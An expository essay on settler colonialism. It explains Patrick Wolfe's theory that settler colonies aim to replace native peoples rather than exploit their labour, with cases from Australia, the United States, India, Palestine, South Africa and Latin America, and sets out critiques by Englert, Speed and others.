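# Settler colonialism as replacement rather than exploitation

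## Colonies that wanted labour and colonies that wanted land

Settler colonialism is colonialism in which newcomers take the land of the people already living there and build their own society on it. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all began this way. Historians usually contrast it with colonies such as British India, where a foreign power ruled a large existing population and profited from its labour, taxes or trade. The contrast is centuries old, but in the 1990s Patrick Wolfe, a historian and anthropologist working in Australia, turned it into a theory about what settlers do to native societies.

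A *colony*, in the broad sense now usual, is a territory ruled by another country, called its *metropole*. *Natives* are the people who lived in the territory before the colonisers came, and their descendants. A *settler* comes to stay and helps found a new political order on the land. An *exploitation colony*, which some historians call a franchise or dependent colony, is one whose rulers profit mainly from the labour, taxes or trade of the existing population. In a *settler colony*, the newcomers stay, take the land and build their own society on it.

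The word "colony" once referred only to settlements. *Colonialism versus Imperialism* (Arneil, 2023) traces it to the Latin *colonia*, a farming settlement to which a mother city, or metropolis, sent its surplus people. For about three hundred years, English writers used "plantation" as a synonym, meaning the planting of people. According to the University of Zurich's *Definition of Colonialism*, in the nineteenth century people also began to use the word "colony" for the African and Asian possessions of the great powers, whether or not anyone from the conquering country had settled there.

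The change annoyed Finley (1976), a historian of the ancient world. In *Colonies*, he wanted to keep the word for places where emigrants had settled on land that had belonged to someone else, and which remained dependencies of the country the emigrants had left. By this definition Kenya was a colony but neighbouring Uganda was not, and he thought it too obvious to discuss that British India was not one either. Few people use the word that way now, but his requirement that emigrants settle on other people's land still distinguishes settler colonies from other colonies.

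### British India and south-eastern Australia

The British governed both places in the same decades but ran them very differently, as shown by who did the work, who held the land, and whether the colonists meant to stay.

In India, the British relied on local labour. The East India Company, a trading corporation with its own army, won the right to collect Bengal's land revenue in 1765, and taxes on farmland later paid for much of British rule. Officials used two main systems to collect them. Under the *zamindari* system, they set a sum for each landlord, who recovered it from the peasants on his estate; under the *ryotwari* system, they taxed the cultivator directly. Finley judged the effect on the peasantry ruinous, but neither system settled British farmers on the land.

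The Britons who went to India were officials, soldiers and merchants, and later managers of estates where Indians picked the tea. Finley wrote that such people in dependencies of this kind thought of themselves as "sojourners, not migrants", and the great majority were right. India had no large settler population when British rule ended in 1947. Algeria did have one at independence, and some 800,000 settlers left within six months of the end of its war of independence.

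In south-eastern Australia the colonists did most of the work themselves. The British founded Sydney in 1788 as a penal colony, and convicts, followed by free migrants, built the towns and tended the sheep whose wool went to English mills. (Finley left convict labour out of his scheme as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with the first fifty years of New South Wales.) When employers ran short of workers, they sought more from Britain. The political economist Edward Gibbon Wakefield worried that land was so cheap that labourers would buy farms and stop working for wages. He proposed raising the price of land and using the proceeds to pay for new workers' passage.

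The Crown treated the whole country as its own to grant or sell. In 1835 the colonist John Batman tried to get land around what is now Melbourne through a treaty with Aboriginal elders, but the governor declared the treaty void, saying the land belonged to the Crown. Australian law accepted land claims from Aboriginal people who could prove a continuous presence on their land only after the High Court's *Mabo* decision of 1992 (Schayegh 2024, *Settler colonial studies*), when the colonists' descendants had long had their own state.

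Gartrell's *“Colonialism” and The Fourth World* (1986) compares what governments had to do in the two kinds of colony. In what she called a colony of administration, such as Uganda, officials had to get a surplus out of native farmers or labourers. They levied taxes, set minimum acreages for cash crops, offered imported goods as an incentive, and tried, often unsuccessfully, to keep subsistence farming productive enough to feed the workforce. Officials in the temperate settler colonies had to find willing emigrants, ship them over, record their claims to land and clear the natives off it. They did not have to turn the natives into a disciplined labour force, because they expected the settlers to supply their own labour.

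### Settlers and migrants

Settlers bring their own political order with them, while migrants join one that already exists. A family that moved from Naples to Melbourne in the 1950s meant to stay, as settlers do, but it was a migrant family because it came in under Australian rules and answered to Australian courts. The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani drew the same line in *Neither Settler nor Native* (2020), where he argued that immigrants come unarmed and look for a homeland, while settlers come armed and cannot have a homeland without a state.

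In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More described colonies founded to take land, in a passage that Finley thought writers on colonies had overlooked. When the Utopians have too many people, they found a colony on the nearest mainland, wherever the natives have land they do not farm, and live there under Utopian laws. The natives then face the same choice as a migrant, to fit in with someone else's order or leave. Those who accept the laws may stay and merge with the newcomers. The Utopians drive out those who refuse and make war on any who resist, holding that people who leave soil idle have no right to keep others off it.

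The distinction between colonists and migrants is less clear for the tens of millions of Europeans who crossed to the Americas after most of the colonies there had become independent states. Finley treated them as migrants to post-colonial countries, and by the political test he was right. But many of them took up farms on land that the United States or Argentina had only just seized from native peoples, and a native family on that land had little reason to care whether the farmer had helped found the state or had recently arrived in it.

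Having their own political order also gave settlers a reason to quarrel with the metropole. *Settler Economies in World History* uses the historians Caroline Elkins and Susan Pedersen's phrase "dual defeat" for the outcome, in which settlers defeated the natives and also defeated or weakened the imperial power that had kept the settlers dependent. So while independence removed the colonisers from power in India, it left them in power in Australia, no longer subject to imperial authority.

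### How writers sorted colonies before Wolfe

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1841 that a conqueror can subordinate the inhabitants and govern them, or can "replace the former inhabitants with the conquering race". Kumar (2023) places the passage at the head of *Colony and Empire, Colonialism and Imperialism*. A century and a half before Tocqueville, John Locke had defended settlement while condemning conquest. On Arneil's reading, Locke denied that conquest gave anyone a right to the possessions of the conquered, but held that settlers earned property in the "waste" land of America by farming it. Locke had reason to know that natives farmed too, since Arneil points out that his own library held accounts of them teaching settlers how to grow crops.

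Many of the nineteenth-century writers who sorted colonies into types were promoting a policy. French economists and lawyers, nearly all of whom favoured expansion, distinguished *colonies d'exploitation* from *colonies de peuplement* (colonies of settlement). Friedrich Engels made a similar distinction in a letter of 1892 that Finley quotes. He predicted that Canada, the Cape and Australia, with their European populations, would all become independent, while the European working class would have to take over India, Algeria and other "simply subjugated" countries for a time and then lead them to independence. The forecast was wrong, and the classification was also doubtful because Algeria had many settlers.

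D. K. Fieldhouse, in *The Colonial Empires* (1965), gave historians a finer scheme of four classes, which Moran (2008), in *white settler society*, summarises:

- **Occupation.** In the more densely populated parts of Africa and South-East Asia, Europeans exploited the inhabitants for labour and goods and then used them as a market for surplus European products. Some Europeans settled, but settlement was not the main aim.
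- **Plantation.** A small number of Europeans grew crops such as sugar with imported workers, most of them slaves.
- **Mixed settlement.** A substantial settler minority lived off native labour, as in much of Spanish America.
- **Pure settlement.** The settlers displaced the natives and did most of the work themselves.

George Fredrickson, a historian of racism, drew on the same classes in *The Arrogance of Race* (1988) when he compared the United States with South Africa.

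Colonies can mostly be distinguished by where their workers came from and how many of their inhabitants were settlers, which Gartrell made the two axes of a grid. Uganda falls near one corner, with native labour and few or no settlers. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fall at the opposite corner, with many settlers and free European labour. Kenya and Southern Rhodesia lie between, because settlers there took land permanently and had natives work it. According to Finley, Southern Rhodesia in 1965 had 219,500 whites and just over four million Africans, and the government had set aside 35.7 million acres for the whites and 44.4 million for the Africans. He added that the acreage understates the gap, since the white land was more productive and closer to the railways.

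Donald Denoon approached the subject from a labour colony, teaching at the University of Papua New Guinea from 1971 to 1982. Schayegh reports that his students' questions about Australia influenced a 1979 text in which Denoon argued that settler colonialism needed its own category. His *Settler Capitalism* (1983) compared six societies: Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Argentina, Uruguay and Chile. All six began as outposts with more strategic than economic value. European migrants and money poured in during the nineteenth century, and Denoon thought the prospect of wealth from exports attracted them more than their arrival created it. By 1900 all six were rich by the standards of the time, but they also relied heavily on foreign capital and a few raw exports, which "dependency" theorists blamed for poverty elsewhere.

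For Denoon, the organisation of work set these places apart from the tropical colonies. The two usual forms of tropical farming, plantations and peasant farming, did not become established there. Plantations needed many subordinate workers and a political system willing to back them. Peasants who sold part of their crop did emerge in places, as among some black South Africans around 1900, but the settler order suppressed them within a generation or so, leaving them with wage labour, bare subsistence or both.

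Denoon defined settler societies by their economies, and in his account the settlers mostly displaced or absorbed the natives. Oddly, he left out Canada. He included South Africa, whose mines relied on black labour, so by his definition a settler society could depend on the work of the people it had dispossessed. Schayegh thinks Denoon became less influential than Wolfe because he focused on economics and paired British dominions with South American republics.

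### Two kinds of colony, or two things colonists did

The categories in all of these schemes overlap. Gartrell described her labels as points on a continuum and said that a trading post could grow into a colony of administration and later into a settler colony. A longer typology from the American Historical Association includes "extractive" colonists, who want only a raw material such as beaver fur or guano. They typically depend on native labour and knowledge, yet permanent occupation often follows. Aboriginal stockmen worked on northern cattle stations even in Australia, the standard example of settlement without native labour. In 1966 the Gurindji stockmen struck for equal pay and won with help from the trade unions.

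Finley held that a typology cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less useful for its purpose. Wolfe and the scholars who followed him make a stronger claim, one that can be wrong. They hold that exploiting natives and replacing them follow distinct logics, so that knowing a colony's type is enough to know what its settlers will try to do. Schayegh observes that the same scholars admit wide overlaps in practice, and that a single episode in a settler colony may look just like one in an exploitation colony. Wolfe's school also reserves the name "settler colony" for places where settlers became the majority and won independence, while most historians include places with a privileged settler minority. Kenya and Rhodesia therefore count as evidence about settler colonies for most historians but not for Wolfe's school. The two groups disagree about whether exploitation and replacement are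 two kinds of colonialism or two things that most colonies did, in proportions that varied by place and decade.

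## The argument that replacement is a logic of its own

Patrick Wolfe's case for treating replacement as a separate kind of colonialism starts with what the colonisers wanted. In *Nation and Miscegenation* (1994), he argued that the British in India wanted the surplus that native labour could draw from the land, whereas the British in Australia wanted the land. He restated the argument in a book, *Settler Colonialism and the Transformation of Anthropology* (1999), and in an article, *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), which has 2,483 citations in Scopus.

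### Natives as an obstacle

Wolfe repeated the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose's remark that natives get in the way of settlers just by staying at home. In most of Australia the settlers wanted the country for sheep and cattle, and Wolfe thought grazing left almost no room for sharing it. The animals ate the tubers, shoots and seeds from which the native food plants reproduced, and trampled the waterholes into mud. Soon the livestock were often the only food left, and the graziers defended them with guns. Edward Curr, a settler and official in Victoria, wrote in 1886 that the resulting war in a district usually lasted between six months and ten years, depending on the terrain and how many settlers had moved in.

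A tax collector in Bengal depended on the peasants for revenue, but a grazier gained pasture when the Aboriginal people on his run were gone.

A slave owner therefore gained from every child an enslaved woman bore, because he owned the child, whereas a native child added to a people whose claim stood between the settlers and the land. In 2006 Wolfe singled out farming as especially important to replacement. Farmers can feed themselves, have large families and send for their relatives, and the larger population then wants more land.

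Wolfe uses the removal of the Cherokee as an example. By the 1830s many Cherokee in the south-eastern United States were farming. The nation had a written constitution and a newspaper, and some of its richer members owned black slaves. White Americans had long said that Indians must give way because they did not cultivate the soil, but the government still marched the Cherokee west in 1838. Wolfe argued that their farms had made matters worse for them, because the farms showed that they meant to stay.

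Wolfe defined the *logic of elimination* in 1994 as a sustained institutional tendency to supplant the indigenous population, and he traced it to capitalism's drive to expand. Elimination means the end of a people as a separate society with a claim to its land, which can happen while every member of the people is still alive. Wolfe did not mean a plan that somebody had drawn up, and he thought the motives of Australians alone could not explain the tendency. Historians therefore cannot confirm or refute it simply by reading what settlers wrote about their intentions.

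Wolfe knew that settlers used native workers. By his account, Aboriginal people did every job in the colonies except governing them, including guiding explorers, building fences, herding sheep, mining, diving for pearls and keeping house. He called this a "contradiction" of settler colonisation and considered it secondary to getting territory. His evidence for this ranking is mostly that the settlers stayed. Most did not send their children back to British schools or go home at independence. This shows that they wanted the land for good, but as his critics have pointed out, people can want that and also want someone else to work the land.

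### Dissolving one society and building another

Wolfe wrote in 2006 that settler colonialism "destroys to replace". Settlers dissolve the native society, which he called the negative side, and build their own on the land they have taken, which he called the positive side. He quoted Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, who had written that anyone who wants to replace an old building with a new one must demolish before he constructs.

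Wolfe named three phases of this destruction in Australia: confrontation, carceration and assimilation. During confrontation, Aboriginal people died from killing, disease, starvation and sexual abuse. During carceration, officials and missionaries gathered the survivors on missions and reserves, either by force or by handing out rations there. Most whites believed Aboriginal people were dying out and expected the reserves to be temporary. Feeding people on reserves was much less cruel than shooting them, but it also cleared their country for graziers.

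Aboriginal people did not die out. White men were fathering children with Aboriginal women, often through abuse, and the children usually grew up with their mothers' relatives as members of the native community. Colonists who had talked of "the last of the tribe" began to talk of a "half-caste menace". In 1886 Victoria passed a statute that expelled people of mixed descent from the reserves, which reclassified a substantial part of the Aboriginal population as settlers. This did not work in practice, because the people expelled knew who their families were, and many of them camped near the reserves.

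Officials took Indigenous children, mainly those with some white ancestry, and raised them in institutions or placed them with white families. They told these families nothing about the child's background or, more often, instructed them to hide it. Wolfe considered child removal a purer form of elimination than massacre because it left a living person who could work and marry, and took away only the person's membership of a people with a claim to the land.

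By 2006 his list of such methods also included religious conversion, boarding schools, citizenship and individual land titles. Individual title shows most clearly how a measure can eliminate a people without killing anyone. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the United States divided many reservations into family plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Once owners could sell their plots, many sold them or lost them for unpaid taxes. By the early 1930s Indians held about a third of the land they had held in the 1880s.

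Granting citizenship can also serve replacement, even though most people without it want it, because a citizen deals with the government alone rather than through a tribe that has a treaty with it. From 1953 Congress ended the federal recognition of more than a hundred tribes and bands in the name of giving Indians the same rights and duties as everybody else. Wolfe (2016), in *Traces of History*, compared this kind of equality with the aims of the civil rights movement. Black Americans in those years were demanding that the state treat them the same as whites, while Native Americans were resisting a policy of doing that to them. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?*, he described assimilation as getting rid of natives "by converting them into settlers".

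These methods could also conflict. Wolfe noted that missionaries were among the strongest opponents of removing the south-eastern Indians, because they did not want to lose their converts. He counted both conversion and deportation as elimination, so he cannot have meant that the people who carried out the logic agreed about it.

The positive side is the new society, which needs a story about why it belongs where it is. Settlers cannot easily base that story on having taken the land, so they borrow from the people they took it from. Wolfe's example was the new Parliament House in Canberra, which has a mosaic of a Western Desert design that an Aboriginal artist drew and its ritual owners authorised. The desert is some 3,000 kilometres away, and the Ngunnawal, on whose country the capital stands, got no such recognition.

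### One drop of blood, or a fraction

Wolfe's best evidence comes from the United States, where white authorities classified two subject populations by opposite rules. Under the one-drop rule, any known African ancestry made a person Black. They measured Indian ancestry as a fraction, called *blood quantum*, and each non-Indian parent or grandparent reduced it until the person no longer counted as Indian.

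A white planter's child by an enslaved Black woman was classed as Black, and so were that child's own children, whoever the other parent was. His child by an Indian woman was classed as a "half-breed", and after another white parent or two, the line was no longer classed as Indian. If racial rules had simply recorded biology, or a general dislike of dark skin, there would have been no reason for African descent to be permanent and Indian descent to disappear so easily.

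Wolfe explained the difference by what whites wanted from each group. John Locke had argued that people create property by mixing labour with land. In the American version, as Wolfe put it, Black people supplied the labour, Indians supplied the land, and whites got the property. Owners therefore gained from a rule that kept the descendants of slaves available as slaves, and the enslaved population went on growing after Congress banned the import of slaves in 1808. Settlers gained from a rule that reduced the number of Indians, and with it the number of claims to land. In 1908, for example, Congress lifted the restrictions on selling allotted land for members of the Five Tribes of Oklahoma whom government rolls listed as having less than half Indian blood, which allowed settlers to buy that land.

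Australia provides something like a control, because white Australians called Aboriginal people black but did not apply the one-drop rule to them. Officials classed people of mixed descent as "half-caste", "quadroon" or "octoroon", and regarded the family line as white after that. Wolfe pointed out that they had no category for a person of three-quarters Aboriginal descent, since that would have meant a family becoming more Aboriginal over generations. The fractions were mostly bogus, because officials seldom consulted records of anyone's great-grandparents and assigned the labels by appearance. Aboriginal people thus shared a colour label with African Americans but faced a rule much like the one for Native Americans, whose land whites had also wanted.

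Wolfe also contrasted Australia with places where colonists relied on native labour, such as Latin America and South Africa. There, people of mixed descent could form a recognised group of their own or count as natives. White Australians would tolerate growth only in the settler category, so they could classify people of mixed descent only as settlers.

This argument is stronger for Indians than for Black people, because whites enforced the one-drop rule most strictly after emancipation, when nobody profited any longer from owning Black children. Under slavery, owners had profited from a simpler law. From 1662 in Virginia, a child took the mother's status, so a person could have mostly European ancestors and still be a slave. Wolfe knew about this sequence and called race "a trace of history", meaning that whites went on marking people by the use that earlier colonists had made of their ancestors.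 That may be right, but it explains the later rule as a legacy of slavery, and no longer as a way to increase the number of slaves.

Wolfe himself raised Brazil as a further difficulty. Planters there also built an economy on enslaved Africans, yet Brazilians came to sort people along a continuum of colours, and the state later encouraged intermarriage and white immigration to lighten the population. Since enslaving Africans for the same purpose could go with such a different rule for classifying people, economic interest alone cannot have determined the rule.

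Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 contains both American rules. It defined a white person as someone with no trace of non-white ancestry, but made an exception for people who were one-sixteenth Indian or less. The act illustrates Wolfe's argument well, but the exception is usually explained by the pride some prominent Virginia families took in their descent from Pocahontas, which has nothing to do with land.

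### Mabo and the "structure, not an event"

Wolfe first described invasion as "a structure rather than an event" in his 1994 essay about *Mabo* (1992). In that case, the High Court of Australia held that the people of the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, still had title to their land after British annexation. The court rejected the application to Australia of *terra nullius*, the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody. In December 1993 Parliament passed the Native Title Act to govern claims across the country. Many Australians thought the nation had broken with its past. Pether (1998), in *Principles or skeletons?*, wrote that the decision arguably had the most radical constitutional potential of any in the court's history, partly because of what it made imaginable.

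Writing in July 1994, Wolfe did not believe that native title was a break with the past. To win it, claimants had to prove a "traditional connection" with the land. Most Aboriginal people could not, because settlers or officials had removed them from it. A group's claim therefore grew weaker the more it had lost, and the argument in court moved from what the settlers had done to whether the claimants were traditional enough. Wolfe had seen the same pattern under a 1976 act, which let Aboriginal people claim certain public land in the Northern Territory, but mainly on ritual grounds that came out of 1930s anthropology. The government had dropped a proposal to grant land on the basis of need.

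Wolfe also noticed that the islanders who won the case establishing native title in Australia came from about the nearest thing the country had to an exploitation colony. Colonists in the Torres Strait had mostly wanted workers for the pearling boats, and had left the islanders to live off their own land between seasons. That gave the islanders the continuous occupation the court was looking for. Wolfe feared that the case would therefore be a poor precedent for Aboriginal people on the mainland.

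Wolfe used "structure" to mean that the relationship between settlers and natives had outlasted the conquest. When the British left India in 1947, at least the lawmakers changed. In Australia, settlers kept the land and the power to decide who counted as Aboriginal, which they used in 1886, during the decades of child removal, and again in 1993. On this view, the frontier killings and the Native Title Act belong to one history, in which different methods had the same result for the land. Wolfe acknowledged that many Aboriginal people might be better off after *Mabo*, and that a group that kept its title could have gained significantly.

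He forecast that so few people would benefit from the new law that it would complete the dispossession begun under *terra nullius*. In the south-east he was close to right. In 2002 the High Court dismissed the claim of the Yorta Yorta, whose country on the Murray River settlers had occupied from the 1840s. A trial judge had found that the "tide of history" had washed away their traditional connection. Elsewhere the forecast has proved largely wrong. Courts have recognised native title over more than a third of the continent, although much of that land is remote and the holders often share it with pastoral leaseholders.

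### Elimination without genocide

In the 2006 article, published in a journal of genocide research, Wolfe sought partly to distinguish elimination from genocide. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish jurist who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, meant something broader than mass killing. He described an oppressor first destroying a group's way of life and then imposing its own, which is close to the negative and positive sides of settler colonialism that Wolfe described.

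Wolfe distinguished elimination from genocide, calling settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Genocides have happened where nobody was founding a settler colony, as in Rwanda in 1994, and settlers have sometimes dissolved a native society without a massacre. He thought settler colonialism was a warning sign for genocide, and that historians should ask why elimination turned to mass killing in some places and periods and not in others, which they can do only if they keep the two terms separate.

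Child removal is the hard case. The 1948 United Nations convention counts the forcible transfer of a group's children as genocide if the intent is to destroy the group, and an Australian national inquiry concluded in 1997 that the removals met this definition. Wolfe disliked the compromise term "cultural genocide" because people can take the adjective to mean a milder form of genocide. He suggested "structural genocide" for elimination that continues after the killing has stopped. Most writers have kept "elimination", which has the advantage of not requiring proof of what an official intended.

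### Why a strike would not help

In an exploitation colony the colonised have *leverage*, meaning that others would lose something if they withheld their work, trade or support. Amílcar Cabral, who led the independence movement in Portuguese Guinea, drew some comfort from this, reasoning that rulers who exterminated the natives would be left without the people they had come to rule. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian revolution, likewise argued that the colonist owed his property to the colonial system.

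Wolfe saw good reason for optimism in parts of Africa but none in Australia. Where settlers do their own work, or bring in convicts or slaves to do it, "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous". Indian clerks, railwaymen and taxpayers could make British India very hard to run, whereas a general strike by every Aboriginal person in Melbourne in 1930 would not have closed any workplaces.

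In his account, natives can still withhold their agreement. Settlers want to believe that they hold the country rightfully, and a people that refuses to merge with them keeps the older claim alive. He thought this was why assimilation became the main battleground and why arguments about who is really Aboriginal matter so much. Withholding agreement has had some effect. In 1972 protesters set up an Aboriginal Tent Embassy on the lawns of Parliament House in Canberra, and the Labor government elected at the end of that year soon commissioned an inquiry into how to grant land rights. But a government can withstand embarrassment for much longer than it can ignore an empty treasury or a stopped railway.

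The claim is narrower than it sounds, because natives became superfluous only gradually. Around the Great Lakes, Europeans who wanted furs depended on native traders, and Wolfe held that this middle ground ended only as industry replaced the old trade. Aboriginal stockmen on the northern cattle stations had enough leverage to win equal pay, though Wolfe stressed that employers soon dispensed with them. The presence of settlers does not by itself show that a colony follows the logic of replacement. Fanon's Algeria had hundreds of thousands of settlers, but they depended on Algerian labour, whereas settlers in Victoria did not depend on Aboriginal labour.

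### Veracini's version

Lorenzo Veracini, a Melbourne historian and later editor-in-chief of *Settler Colonial Studies*, distinguished the two more sharply. In his account, colonialism reproduces an unequal relationship, while settler colonialism reproduces a settler population. A viceroy needs Indians to remain both Indian and subordinate, since without them he has nobody to rule. Settlers need more settlers, and they succeed completely when no separate native people remains and so nobody thinks of them as settlers any more.

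He uses the word *transfer* for any way of getting natives out of the settlers' path, and he lists twenty-six kinds, lettered A to Z. Some are physical, as when settlers kill or deport a community. Others change people's legal or social status. Officials may assimilate natives, redefine the category so that fewer people count as native, or declare a native enclave nominally independent so that its inhabitants become foreigners. Still others change only how settlers think or talk about natives. Settlers may treat natives as part of the scenery, confine them to the early part of the national history, claim that natives were also recent arrivals, or regard them as one more ethnic minority in a multicultural country.

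The list helps readers notice that a census form and a removal order can have related effects, but it is less useful for comparing them. A family driven off its land by soldiers has not suffered the same thing as a family left out of a textbook, and counting transfers does not show how much land or how many lives were lost in each one.

Veracini accepts that most colonies combined exploitation with replacement. In *Decolonizing Settler Colonialism* (2017), he replied that the two coexist in tension and define each other, and that any theory has to abstract from particular cases. Two things can be distinct even when they occur together, but it is not obvious how a historian would separate these two in the case of an Aboriginal girl whom officials took from her family and sent out as a domestic servant, because the officials both removed her from her people and put her to work.

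### What would count against the theory

Tony Ballantyne, a New Zealand historian of empire, complained that scholars had defined elimination too broadly for it to be much help in analysis. Veracini answered that elimination has an opposite, the colonial habit of keeping natives different and subordinate, and that one gives meaning to the other. He added that the survival of native peoples does not refute a logic of elimination, because such a logic can exist without elimination being accomplished. He compared this to historians studying plane crashes without believing that every plane must crash.

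The second answer is fair, but it removes the most obvious test of the theory. The first depends on telling the policies apart. Wolfe counted reserves as elimination because they took people off the land, though a reserve also keeps natives different and subordinate. He also counted both absorbing people into white society and excluding them from land rights as elimination. When the government recognised native title, he read the concession as a way to contain the remaining claims. If segregation, absorption, refusal and recognition all confirm the theory, there is little a settler government could do that would contradict it.

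The theory can still be tested if it predicts which way settlers will go when two of their interests conflict. Wolfe's account of racial rules implies one such prediction, that settler states will define natives narrowly wherever land is at stake and can define them more broadly elsewhere. This fits Australia in 1994 well, when officials took a broad view of who was Aboriginal for welfare programmes and elections to Aboriginal bodies, and a strict one for land. It fits New Zealand less well. Since 1974 its law has counted any descendant of a Māori person as Māori, and the Crown has returned some land and paid compensation to tribes that enrol members by descent, with no minimum fraction of Māori ancestry. A defender of Wolfe can point out that the sums are small compared with the losses.

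Wolfe's claim that the logic comes from capitalism can be checked in a similar way. Pelgrom (2025), in *The Ancient Roots of Settler Colonialism*, objects that the field has limited its search for the causes of elimination by concentrating on the modern West. Romans also founded colonies on land they had taken from other peoples. If they dissolved those peoples in order to hold the land, capitalism cannot be a necessary cause of elimination.

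The hardest test of Wolfe's claim that land came first is whether settlers who could have native land or native workers, but not both, chose the land even when the workers were valuable to them. A colony where settlers repeatedly gave up good land to keep a native workforce would count against the claim, as would one where settlers protected native communities because their farms could not run without native workers.

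## The argument that settler colonies exploited and eliminated

In much of Africa and Latin America, settlers got native workers by taking native land. Families who could no longer live off their own fields had little choice but to take work such as mining. Wolfe's critics mostly start from colonies of this kind. They accept that settlers eliminated native societies, but deny that this separates settler colonies from exploitation colonies.

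Sai Englert, a lecturer at Leiden University, argued in a 2020 journal article that settler colonies both exploited and eliminated native peoples, and summarised the argument in Developing Economics' *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?*. He thinks Wolfe's followers generalised from a few English-speaking countries. Settlers also came to stay in Mexico, Peru, Algeria, Kenya and South Africa, where they put native majorities to work on farms and in mines. Colonisers also destroyed native societies in places where few of them meant to live. Englert gives slavery and the famines of British India as examples of this elimination in *Settler colonialism and the birth of global capitalism*. The famines are a weak example, because the British lost taxpayers and gained no land when peasants starved.

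### Dispossession and the quarrel over the proceeds

Colonies also moved from one method to the other. Some early settlers in the Americas survived on the forced labour of native people and later turned to other workers. In Peru the change went the opposite way. *Imperialism and White Settler Colonialism in Marxist Theory*, by the Marxist sociologist John Bellamy Foster, cites the Peruvian writer José Carlos Mariátegui, who held in the 1920s that the Spanish began by exterminating the inhabitants and then enslaved them once labour became the main concern. *Hebrew Labor without Hebrew Workers* (Englert 2023) describes a similar turn in Palestine. The Histadrut, a trade union federation that Zionist workers founded in 1920, tried to keep Palestinians out of the Jewish economy. After 1948 the new state of Israel was short of labour, and employers began to hire Palestinians.

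Englert thinks these colonies had dispossession in common. He borrows the geographer David Harvey's term *accumulation by dispossession*, which means gaining wealth by taking other people's assets rather than by profiting from their paid work. Every class of settlers shares in the taking, since rich and poor settlers both live on land that belonged to someone else. The classes then fight over how to divide the gains. Employers often want to keep native workers because they are cheap, and settler workers want to shut them out for the same reason.

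The quarrel turned into open fighting on the South African goldfields. In 1922 the mine owners planned to give some white miners' jobs to black workers at much lower pay. The white miners struck under a slogan calling on the workers of the world to unite for a white South Africa, and the government suppressed the strike with troops and aircraft. Two years later white voters elected a coalition that included the Labour Party, and in 1926 the coalition wrote a colour bar into mining law.

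Schayegh notes that large-scale Jewish farmers in Palestine employed tens of thousands of Palestinians, and that the Zionist labour movement attacked the farmers for it. The movement preferred the kibbutz, a collective farm that in those years refused to hire Palestinians. Englert writes in *Settler colonialism, Zionism and Palestinian liberation* that the kibbutzim quadrupled their land between 1947 and 1952, when Zionist forces expelled some 750,000 Palestinians.

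So a colony could employ natives and drive them away in the same decade, because different settlers wanted different things. Englert doubts that settler workers will side with the colonised in large numbers while capitalism lasts. Replying to a critic on the British socialist site rs21 (2024), he argued that decolonisation would lower settler workers' living standards, and that the few who supported it, such as the Communists of 1920s Palestine, wanted to abolish capitalism. Australian unions backed the Gurindji stockmen's strike, but equal pay also stopped employers from using Aboriginal men to undercut white workers, so the unions' support is weak evidence against him.

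Englert's account covers far more colonies than Wolfe's but predicts less. If every settler colony rests on dispossession, then dispossession can't help predict whether a colony's Indigenous people will end up in a mine compound or on a remote reserve. Predicting this requires knowing which settlers had more power, and Englert says less about why employers mostly prevailed in Kenya and white workers in Australia.

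Wolfe rejected attempts to merge the two processes, writing that being eliminated is fundamentally different from being exploited for one's labour and that broad words such as "colonialism" hide the difference. His later work gave labour a larger place. In *The Settler Complex*, he observed that settlers in Palestine acquired crops, orchards and whole cities, so the land they seized already had other people's work in it. Whites Writing Whiteness' *Settler colonialism, in the traces* reads his last book as recognising that settlers wanted cheap, subjugated labour as well as territory. That is close to what his critics had argued, but he still put land first.

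### Taking land to get workers

Shannon Speed, an anthropologist and citizen of the Chickasaw Nation, argued in 2017 that colonisers in Latin America had always combined settlement with extraction. According to Carleton College's *Settler Colonialism*, which summarises her article, she objected to Wolfe's contrast between taking land and taking labour. In Mexico and Central America, native people often lost their land through the labour systems. Under the *encomienda*, the Crown granted a Spaniard the labour and tribute of a group of native people, who might later work for him on fields that had been theirs.

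Guatemala after independence is a clear case. In the 1870s a Liberal government that wanted to export coffee opened communal land on the lower slopes to planters and revived a system of forced labour that sent Maya villagers to pick the crop. But the planters did not want all the land. Many highland villages kept fields that were too cold for coffee, and the pickers lived off these fields between harvests, so the planters did not have to feed them all year. This is closer to the Torres Strait, which Wolfe regarded as something like an exploitation colony, than to Victoria.

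Latin American governments also tried to absorb native peoples into the nation. In the twentieth century many promoted *mestizaje*, the ideal of a people of mixed European and native descent. M. Bianet Castellanos argues that this ideal served to eliminate Indigenous identities. Wolfe had instead attributed the mixed population to the colonists' need for native labour. The existence of that population is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing whether a village lost its land when its people began to count as *mestizo*, which happened in some places and not in others.

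South Africa is the hardest case for Wolfe. Europeans settled at the Cape from 1652, took most of the country and stayed, yet he called it a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony. Whites there lived off African labour, never became a majority and eventually lost power.

The Natives Land Act of 1913 set aside about 7 per cent of the country for Africans, who were two-thirds of the population, and stopped them from buying or renting land in most of the rest. A 1936 law raised the share to about 13 per cent. White farmers wanted the 1913 act partly to turn black tenants who farmed for themselves into labourers. The reserves also suited mine owners, because a miner whose family grew food at home could accept a wage too low to support them. The historian Robin D. G. Kelley wrote in 2017, in a passage that Foster quotes, that colonists in Africa "wanted land and the labor, but not the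 people". He meant that they tried to break up stable communities and the cultures that helped people resist.

South Africa therefore looks like a counterexample to Wolfe's theory, since whites left some land in native hands partly to keep a workforce. But Wolfe had already classed it as a colony that exploited native labour, not as a settler colony. He had reason to, because whites there did depend on African workers. However, if a colony stops counting as a settler colony whenever its settlers come to rely on native labour, then the claim that settler colonies eliminate natives instead of exploiting them is partly true by definition.

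Even members of Wolfe's school were uneasy about leaving out South Africa. Cavanagh (2012), a founding editor of *Settler Colonial Studies*, wrote a master's thesis in Johannesburg to show that South Africa shares the basic condition of other settler nations. Thiven Reddy traces South Africa's state, capitalism and idea of citizenship to settler colonialism. The South African magazine New Frame compared the country with the United States, where settlers also used their law to decide who belonged to a tribe and which land a member could use.

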